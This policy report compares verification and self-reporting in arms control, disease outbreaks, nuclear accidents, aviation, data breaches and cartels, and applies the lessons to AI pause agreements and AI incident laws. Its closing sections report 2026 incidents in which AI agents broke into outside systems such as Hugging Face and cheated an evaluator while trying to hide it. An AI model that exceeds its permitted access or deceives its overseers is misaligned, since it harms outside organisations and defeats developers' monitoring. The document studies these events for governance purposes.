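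The United States also had to protect its sources. Coats says that Russia answered each complaint with denials, counter-accusations and demands for more information, to learn how the Americans had found out. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the United States published its Russian name in late 2017, and then denied that it could fly as far as the United States alleged. In January 2019 Russia offered to put the missile on display, but a stationary display would reveal little about its range, and the United States insisted that Russia destroy it.

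Washington had few good ways to respond. Defence Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, which was a reason to avoid a drastic response. Leaving the treaty ended the American handicap, but it also released Russia from limits that Coats thought it probably wanted to escape. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia has since added other missiles of this class, while the United States has been developing launchers for its own.

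### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. It ties the speed of its checks to how long the conversion would take, and does so more explicitly than any other monitoring system.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. Conversion time is how long a government would need to turn that material into a bomb's metal parts. The table's last column gives the agency's traditional goals for detecting a sudden removal.

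| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused compounds or mixtures | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

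The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the government has already built every facility it needs, tested the process, and made the rest of the bomb, and they leave out the time it takes to move the material and assemble the weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the IAEA may accept a longer detection time where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

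By this rule, the monthly goal is already too slow for metal. Suppose inspectors come exactly every 30 days and always notice missing material. A government that takes some just after a visit has 30 days until the next one and needs at most ten. If inspectors instead come at random and without warning, but still once every 30 days on average, the chance of a visit in any ten-day period is about 28 percent. Unpredictable visits would therefore add some deterrence without being more frequent.

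A government could also take small amounts over many months. Inspectors check for this by comparing a plant's records with its stock, usually over a year. FDD (2017) reports that in practice the agency gives more weight to this accounting than to its timeliness goals.

The detection goals allow no time for a response. If detection takes as long as conversion, governments may learn of the conversion on the day the weapon parts are ready, and they still have to argue about what to do. With plutonium metal, even instant detection leaves them at most ten days to act. The surest way to gain time is to keep dangerous material out of a country, or in a form that takes months to convert.

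### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let a safeguards agreement take effect until April 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and that the amount was about 90 grams. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The inspectors couldn't tell how much plutonium was missing, but radioactive traces let them detect work finished before they arrived.

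In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence. The United States considered bombing the site, but that October the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

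The freeze held at the reactor for eight years, with inspectors present. But by about 2000, and perhaps earlier, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium. American intelligence became confident of this in the summer of 2002, and US diplomats confronted North Korea in October. The oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993.

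Everyone therefore knew immediately that inspectors could no longer monitor about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The IAEA estimates that converting such material for use in a bomb takes one to three months. Talks among six governments began in August 2003, seven months after North Korea's withdrawal, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Faster detection couldn't have helped in 2003, because the United States and its partners had already stopped the oil shipments, the only benefit they could quickly withdraw.

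### The Iran deal

Iran's July 2015 agreement with six world powers dealt with this problem more directly. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Iran agreed to run about 5,000 simple centrifuges, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched compound. Inspectors watched the declared sites continuously or visited them often.

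The one-year breakout time had to cover some slow procedures. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, resolving the dispute could take up to 24 days. A complaint about a serious violation could take about another 35 days to reach the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after that unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Together, these steps could take about three months, leaving nine for inspectors to notice suspicious activity and for sanctions or force to have an effect. With the earlier breakout time of two or three months, the procedure alone could have taken all the available time.

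The Iran nuclear deal collapsed even though inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. The United States left openly in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year, gave warning, and exceeded its limit on stockpiled enriched uranium on 1 July 2019. The IAEA confirmed this the same day. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's complaints procedure in January 2020 but didn't move to restore UN sanctions until August 2025. Those sanctions returned that September, more than six years after Iran's first breach.

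During those years Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and ended much of the inspectors' extra access. By early 2023 a senior American defence official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, shorter than the 24 days allowed for an access dispute. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. American bombers struck three nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium. In October 2025 Iran declared that all the deal's limits had expired, so by the start of 2026 nothing remained of the deal in practice.

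The bombing did more physical damage to Iran's programme than sanctions had, but it also took away most of the outside world's ability to monitor what remained.

### Late detection, weak response and open exit

| Case | When it began | When others knew | When they said so | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | Preparations by spring 1961 | Shortly before the announcement of 30 August 1961 | The same evening | US underground tests within weeks, atmospheric tests after almost eight months |
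| Soviet biological weapons | Expansion in 1971, breach from 1975 | Suspicion in 1979, firm evidence in 1989 | Questions in 1980, private protest in 1990 | Private pressure, some visits, talks until 1996 |
| Russian 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | Suspicion by 2008 | Privately in 2013, publicly in 2014 | Talks, then US withdrawal in 2019 |
| North Korean plutonium | 1989 or earlier | 1992 | Early 1993 | Threats, then a freeze in 1994 |
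| North Korean enrichment and exit | By about 2000 | Enrichment in 2002, exit at once | October 2002, January 2003 | Stopped oil shipments, talks from August 2003 |
| US exit from the Iran deal | May 2018 | At once | At once | Other parties tried to keep the deal alive |
| Iranian breaches | July 2019 | The same day | The same day | Complaint in 2020, UN sanctions in 2025 |

The Soviet biological programme is the clearest failure of detection. North Korea's enrichment work is a partial failure, because the United States needed at least two years to be sure of it. Earlier warning might also have helped in 1961, but only if the Americans had detected preparations that broke no promise and then started preparations of their own.

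Weak or slow responses did more harm than failures of detection in the cases of Russia's 9M729 missile and Iran's breaches, and they let the Soviet biological programme continue after 1989. The governments responding to these violations knew enough to act years before they did. Sometimes they had sensible reasons to wait, such as a more important negotiation or a violation that did them little harm. These cases support Iklé's argument that a cheat can count on others having different priorities.

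North Korea openly left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States openly left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Secret monitoring adds nothing once a government announces what it is doing. An agreement can prepare for open withdrawal only by slowing it, penalizing it, or ensuring that a government that leaves is still far from a decisive gain.

Fast detection was still useful in some of these cases. The IAEA's quick finding in 1992 led to a crisis and then to an eight-year freeze on North Korean plutonium production. In 2019, constant monitoring in Iran prevented the kind of dispute over evidence that had gone on for years with the 9M729, although it didn't make anyone respond.

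### What the record leaves out

These cases can't show how often faster detection prevents cheating. A government that decides against a secret programme because it expects to be caught leaves no violation for historians to study. Both sides destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty and let inspectors in for 13 years, even though the treaty looks like a failure in the table.

Governments also tend to sign agreements that they can check. After the moratorium collapsed, they failed to agree on inspections for a complete test ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but still allowed underground tests. Gan lists nuclear limits, the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris climate agreement as precedents for an AI pause, and notes that each relied on terms the parties could check.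 Coe and Vaynman's work implies that the agreements that would have needed the most dangerous inspections were mostly never signed. A good record among signed treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well an agreement would work where monitoring is hard.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, because governments signed it with no way to check compliance. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it risked less by signing than if it had disarmed in exchange for other countries' promises.

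Violations that stay secret are also missing from the record, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose many secret programmes start at the same time and each has about a 5 percent chance a year of being discovered, so that discovery takes 20 years on average. After 20 years, outsiders would have discovered only 63 percent of them, in an average of 8.4 years. Anyone who studied only those known cases would think detection was more than twice as fast as it was. The Soviet biological programme might have stayed secret for longer if Pasechnik hadn't defected.

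### Where AI differs

The IAEA can publish a table of conversion times because they change slowly, but a similar table for an AI pause would need regular revision. In Gan's model, computing power grows while both countries comply, so a later breakout takes less time. Seaborg had the same worry in 1961 about a treaty that would ban nuclear tests but not preparations for them. Gan credits earlier writers with parts of this argument. Baker (2023) drew on nuclear verification to stress the need for quick detection and rules that change with the technology, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) pointed out that technical advances can make deterrence temporary.

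AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls as methods improve, and knowledge of those methods can spread without any physical shipment. A limit that was safe when the parties signed might therefore allow a breakout a few years later. Russia's tests also suggest that a developer could do part of a forbidden project as permitted research and part as ordinary customer service, and inspectors would have to work out that the two belonged together.

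Restarting may be easier in AI than it was in nuclear testing. A paused developer would still be serving customers and doing safety research, so it would keep most of its staff and all its chips in use. In Gan's example, a slow restart would keep the pause from beginning. If a paused leader took almost eight months to restart, as the United States did with atmospheric tests, a finding would have to arrive within about four months of the start of a breakout. Gan's countries won't pay for monitoring that thorough, and need a window of at least 6.9 months. An agreement could help by letting each side rehearse a restart under inspection, though from outside a rehearsal might look like preparation to cheat.

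Evidence of AI work could also disappear sooner. North Korea's plutonium work left traces that inspectors could read years later, whereas an AI developer can delete its records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that EU rules require companies to keep certain AI logs for only six months, which may be too short to recognise an attack that built up slowly. Those rules weren't written for treaties, but the 9M729 treaty dispute lasted more than ten times as long as the six months they require. Inspectors of an AI pause would need records that the developer couldn't alter, kept for at least as long as the pause lasted.

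The largest difference between arms control and AI may be how much harm a late response does. The Soviet tests, the biological weapons and the 9M729 didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage, partly because the United States kept a nuclear arsenal that could survive all of them. Washington could therefore safely take eight months, or even eleven years, to respond. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, as Aschenbrenner expects, an agreement would fail with delays like these. North Korea is the nearest parallel, since it had probably separated the plutonium by the time the talks began, and the other governments could only bargain over what would happen to it.

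## What mandatory reporting did in other fields

Rules on disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, aviation and data breaches require the people involved to report incidents themselves, often within hours or days, whereas arms inspectors look for what a government is hiding. Experience in these fields suggests that the deadline matters less than what happens to those who report and whether the news would have come out anyway.

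### The price of reporting an outbreak

Under rules that the World Health Organization (WHO) first issued in 1951, governments had to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. The WHO couldn't punish governments for failing to report, and they often didn't report because they feared losing trade and tourists. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, by Cash and Narasimhan, describes what happened to India when it did report.

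In September 1994 a hospital in the Indian city of Surat admitted seven patients with pneumonia-like symptoms, and two died within a day. Officials could have waited a week for laboratory results, but they declared an outbreak of plague at once. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. Within a week, countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights, and Italy barred all Indian goods from its ports, although the WHO had asked countries not to impose restrictions. India lost at least 2.2 million tourists, and most estimates put the total cost at more than $2 billion. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak, but an Indian institute later reported that no case met the WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Peru and Vietnam had more confirmed cases in those years and faced no restrictions.

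A 24-hour rule asks for a report when the evidence is weakest, and India's trading partners didn't wait for better evidence before they reacted.

During the SARS outbreak, the old rules gave the WHO no authority to warn other countries without China's agreement. According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), an internet monitoring system alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. China dismissed the WHO's first request for information. After a second request in February, it confirmed an outbreak and said it was under control. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, 105 days after the first signal.

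Governments agreed in 2005 on new International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007 and cover any event that may become an international emergency. If a government won't cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can now share what it has learned from unofficial sources. The 24-hour rule remains, but in the text that the Council of the EU has published, the 24 hours run from the government's assessment of the event, so the deadline doesn't apply to an outbreak that nobody has noticed.

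### When a government gains by reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model a government whose doctors have just found an outbreak. If it reports, the WHO sends medical help, but trading partners impose sanctions. If it stays silent, it avoids the sanctions and accepts a higher risk of a full epidemic. It reports if

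S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y,

where S is the cost of the sanctions, y is the cost of an epidemic to the country, and p(0) and p(c) are the chances of an epidemic without and with help.

Suppose an outbreak has a 50 percent chance of becoming an epidemic that would cost the government 100, and outside help would lower that chance to 20 percent. The help is worth 30, so the government reports the outbreak only if the sanctions that follow would cost it 30 or less. Paying for its laboratories doesn't change this decision, because that money is already spent when the government decides whether to report. The sanctions also affect how hard it looks for outbreaks. If they cost 20, finding one is worth only 10 to the government, and if they cost 30, it is worth nothing.

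Trading partners may also restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, because they suspect an outbreak there. This makes reporting more attractive, since the country would lose some trade even if it stayed silent. The next table uses invented numbers, with help still worth 30.

| Situation | Sanctions if silent | Sanctions after a report | Extra cost of reporting | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
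| Partners trust silence | 0 | 35 | 35 | No |
| Partners are suspicious | 15 | 35 | 20 | Yes |
| Partners are suspicious, but tests improve | 5 | 40 | 35 | No |

In the last row, better tests make a report more alarming and the absence of one more reassuring, which together stop the government from reporting. The version published four years later, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), makes the weaker claim that better detection may not promote disclosure. It also finds that informal sources, such as rumours, are less likely to discourage reporting.

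### Whether governments reported more

African countries' reports of meningitis offer a rare test of how incentives affect reporting, because reporting first carried a greater penalty and later brought a reward. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. From 1996, countries that could show an epidemic received subsidised vaccine. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracks 54 countries through both changes. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once reporting brought vaccine, the share rose by about 6 points a year relative to that trend. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not follow this pattern.

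Reporting fell most steeply outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with a history of large outbreaks. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly reported no cases. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that their study can't prove causation. The WHO standardised its reporting method around 1996, which could also explain some of the rise in reporting. But the new method should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

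The effect of the 2007 rules is harder to judge. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) studied 347 outbreaks. The median outbreak took 20 days to discover, 32 to become public and 49 to appear in a WHO report. After June 2007, outbreaks were discovered at an 84 percent higher rate, but the time until the public heard about them did not improve significantly. Discovery had also begun to speed up before the rules took effect, with the sharpest difference around 2005. A study of reporting delays and country transparency, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks…*, associates the rules' adoption with shorter delays for those two diseases, but acknowledges that a sharp fall in 2003 may have distorted the result.

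Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* uses data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 to examine whether delays come from weak surveillance or from reluctance to report. She finds evidence that reluctance also causes delay, so better laboratories alone may not be enough to prevent it. Her other work shows that governments have good reason to be reluctant. During the 2009 flu pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice, and about a quarter of states did the same during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that leaders imposed the barriers in 2009 to protect themselves from criticism at home. In *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017), she argues that the WHO's declaration of an emergency can provoke barriers, because governments face no added consequences for imposing them.

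Ge finds a clearer effect from the WHO's new power to publish. In her model, countries with close ties to the major Western powers report anyway, because they expect help and few barriers. Isolated countries expect little help and many barriers, so they hide an outbreak unless the WHO would reveal it. Data on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 fit this model. After the reform, countries whose United Nations votes differed more from those of the United States appeared more often in the WHO's outbreak reports. The estimated effect is more than four times as large under one statistical method as under another. The WHO also publishes these reports itself, and Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) caution in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* that it chooses which outbreaks to include. Ge's result holds when she drops reports that show no sign of government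 cooperation.

If she is right, the duty to report had little effect while governments could keep outbreaks secret, and they became more open once they no longer could. But her model also implies that isolated countries now face severe barriers and get little help, so being forced to disclose outbreaks harms them.

### South Africa and the 2024 amendments

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch researchers then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported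 it. Britain and the United States lifted their bans by the end of December.

South Africa suffered for its ability to detect the variant as well as its decision to report it, since a country with weaker laboratories might not have noticed it. The experience didn't stop its scientists from looking, and in 2022 they reported two more Omicron lineages. However, South Africa had strong independent scientists whose reputations depended on publishing.

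WHO members adopted amendments to the rules in June 2024, and the amended text has applied since 19 September 2025, according to the WHO. The amendments keep the 24-hour rule, add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", and set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and response. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported. If Worsnop is right, a higher level of alarm could provoke more barriers unless something restrains the countries that impose them. The money should help governments find outbreaks, but in Malani and Laxminarayan's model it wouldn't lead them to report what they found.

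### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. Under the convention, a country that has an accident must immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, any state that the radiation might reach and significantly affect. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and it makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

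Governments have had few occasions to use the convention. Japan informed the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the 2011 earthquake, but it could hardly have kept such a disaster secret. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members about the source, and none acknowledged a release. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could also have argued that the convention didn't apply.

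Outside detection has made a large release almost impossible to hide, but it can't force a government to explain a small one. Other operators would need that explanation to avoid the same accident.

### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to the rest of the industry.

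The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of near misses. The US aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots, controllers and other staff now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

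The European Union combined a similar promise with a duty to report. Since 2015, aviation staff there have had 72 hours to report a serious safety event to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Employers and governments can't use the report to punish honest mistakes, but this protection doesn't cover deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. Denmark had already made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment under a 2001 law. Reports from its air traffic controllers then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, so the earlier count had been a poor measure of how often things went wrong.

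It's much harder to show that reporting made flying safer. Fatal accidents became far rarer over the same decades, but aircraft also gained better collision and terrain warnings, and crew training improved. No comparable group of airlines went without reporting. The number of reports doesn't show whether flying became safer either, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report.

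California's reporting rules for self-driving cars allow better measurement. Companies testing the cars must report every collision within ten days, and the state also collects the miles driven, so researchers can tell whether a rise in collisions reflects more dangerous driving or just more driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these records with a database built from press coverage. Between July 2014 and February 2025, the database recorded 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with an average delay of 170 days, and it recorded none in more than half of the months.

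Companies can still mislead regulators when reporting is mandatory. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company's first reports left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, after learning of the dragging from another agency. The state punished Cruise for the omission as well as the danger, which gave other companies a reason to report fully.

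### Data breaches

California's breach law, which took effect in 2003, required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Most other American states followed over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the differences in timing to compare states that had such a law with states that didn't yet. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average.

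That effect is modest, and it may have come about because companies protected data better to avoid the embarrassment of a notice, or because customers who received one protected themselves. The study relies on complaints to a federal agency, so it misses victims who never complained. A notice might also have prompted more victims to complain, in which case the true effect would be larger.

Some companies still hid breaches. Hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, and the company paid them $100,000 and told nobody for a year. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction. The breach became public after new managers took over, and a company can't count on avoiding a change in management.

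### Cartels and the first to confess

Companies that secretly fix prices have no general duty to report themselves. The US Department of Justice instead offers full immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses, and the others can expect heavy fines. The department received about one application a year until 1993, when it made immunity automatic for a company that came forward before an investigation began. Applications then rose to about one a month.

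Offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses makes each member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose a company expects to earn another 30 from a cartel and faces a 20 percent chance of a fine of 100. Staying in is worth 10 on average. But if another member confesses first, the company loses the profit and certainly pays the fine. If it thinks the chance of that is above about 9 percent, it does better to confess, which gives up the profit but avoids the fine.

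Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested whether the leniency programme deterred cartels. Secret cartels can't be counted, so he studied how the number of discoveries changed over time. If the programme made detection easier, discoveries should jump at first. If it also discouraged new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there would be fewer left to find. Twenty years of cases showed this pattern. His estimates imply that detection rose by about 60 percent and cartel formation fell by a similar proportion. The later fall could have other causes, such as prosecutors concentrating on a few large international cases, so the size of the deterrent effect is less certain than the initial jump.

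### How AI developers compare

| Event | What the reporter risks | Who gains from the report | Can others find out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Trade and travel bans | Rival exporters and resorts | Usually, within weeks |
| Nuclear accident | Blame, claims and plant closures | Other energy producers, slightly | Yes, if the release is large |
| Aviation near miss | Little, if the law protects the reporter | Other crews | Rarely |
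| Data breach | Lawsuits, repair costs and lost customers | Competitors, to some extent | Often, but sometimes years later |
| Cartel | Lawsuits from customers | The company that confesses first | Yes, if another member confesses |
| Near miss in an AI laboratory | Customers, investors and secrets | Rival developers | Rarely, unless it affects outsiders |

AI developers' situation is most like that of countries that report disease outbreaks. In both cases, most of the punishment for reporting comes from others who act in their own interest, and the authority that receives the report can't control them. Aviation's promise not to punish pilots who report works because the regulator itself decides whether to suspend a licence. An AI regulator could waive its own fines, but it couldn't stop customers from moving to a rival. A safe harbour copied from aviation would therefore remove a smaller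 share of what AI developers fear than of what pilots fear.

As with a pilot's mistake, only insiders know about most near misses in an AI laboratory. Some are more visible. *Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems, whose owners could notice the intrusion. Under a reporting law, laboratories would probably report incidents like these more honestly than a model's misbehaviour in a sealed test, even though the test might give the earlier warning.

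The rule that grants leniency to the first cartel member to confess would not suit a single developer's accident well. A cartel member gains an advantage by confessing because it exposes its rivals, while a developer that reports its own accident exposes only itself. The rule would suit a violation that several parties know about, such as two companies secretly breaking a joint pause. Whistleblower protection can create a similar incentive to report first within one company.

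Another approach, as with the meningitis vaccine, is to give those who report a problem something they can use only if the problem is real. For an AI developer, this might be expert help in containing a runaway agent. Such help would probably matter less to a large developer than vaccine did to a poor country, since the developer may already employ the best experts. The joint pause that Alaga and Schuett propose would be worth more to a large developer, but the developer would benefit from the pause even if the problem weren't real.

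An AI regulator could also copy the WHO's power to publish without the reporting party's consent. The WHO can use that power because it has its own sources, including press reports and doctors in the affected country. To learn about events inside a laboratory, an AI regulator would need equivalents, such as embedded evaluators and employees protected from retaliation. Even then, reports can be held up before they reach the regulator. Field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, before any government had to decide whether to tell the WHO. An engineer who sees a near miss may likewise need several managers to pass on the report, whereas a pilot can write to NASA directly.

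## AI reporting laws and the incidents and pauses of 2026

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, too late to cover the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Developers sometimes took weeks to realise what had happened.

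### What developers have to report

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this results in death or injury.
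- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. Deception is therefore the main way a near miss can still qualify.

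New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

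The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that a voluntary code of practice turns this duty into detailed procedures. The code sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

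| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

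In both states, an incident that threatens lives goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

The American fines are small. Both states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company liable for it. If a developer saw a 20 percent chance that California would discover an unreported incident, the expected fine for not reporting it would be $200,000, and an embarrassing report could easily cost more. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

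California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer in New York therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. But neither deadline helps if the people who see the warning signs don't recognise them.

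Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California can share the reports with other parts of government, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary of them. Neither law requires the state to warn other developers. California also requires large developers to send it confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries might include a near miss that no developer had to report as an incident.

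Most other countries require less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, compares four areas of AI governance and finds that incident reporting is the area most often without rules. Where a rule exists, it usually names a body to report to but leaves the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

### Why most known incidents seem to fall outside California's law

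In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examine 18 incidents, made public between February and September 2026, in which AI agents departed from their instructions or limits. They conclude that nearly all of the incidents appear to fall outside SB 53, but they leave it to a separate legal analysis to determine whether any particular incident meets the law's thresholds.

The finding needs careful interpretation because the 18 incidents include controlled simulations and an academic pricing experiment, which nobody would expect a developer to report as accidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the more important test. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) calls it the first publicly documented case, as far as he knows, of AI systems autonomously attacking an organisation that wasn't part of the experiment. Nobody died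 or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only California's deception clause could apply.

That clause is hard to interpret here. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it had targeted OpenAI's own controls or monitoring and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could plausibly argue that these conditions weren't met, and the company makes the first judgement.

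The EU's rules might fit better, because the code explicitly covers cyberattacks. It is less clear how they apply to unreleased models, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What happened and who disclosed it

The next table sets out the best-documented cases. Most of the details come from Lemieux and Abouzeid.

| Event | When someone noticed | Who disclosed it | What followed |
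|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 10 to 12 July | OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Outside review, stricter internal rules, training pause in August |
| Claude models reached real organisations' systems in four incidents during cyber tests | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic: three incidents on 30 July, a fourth on 9 September | Anthropic halted some tests and training; METR began a review |
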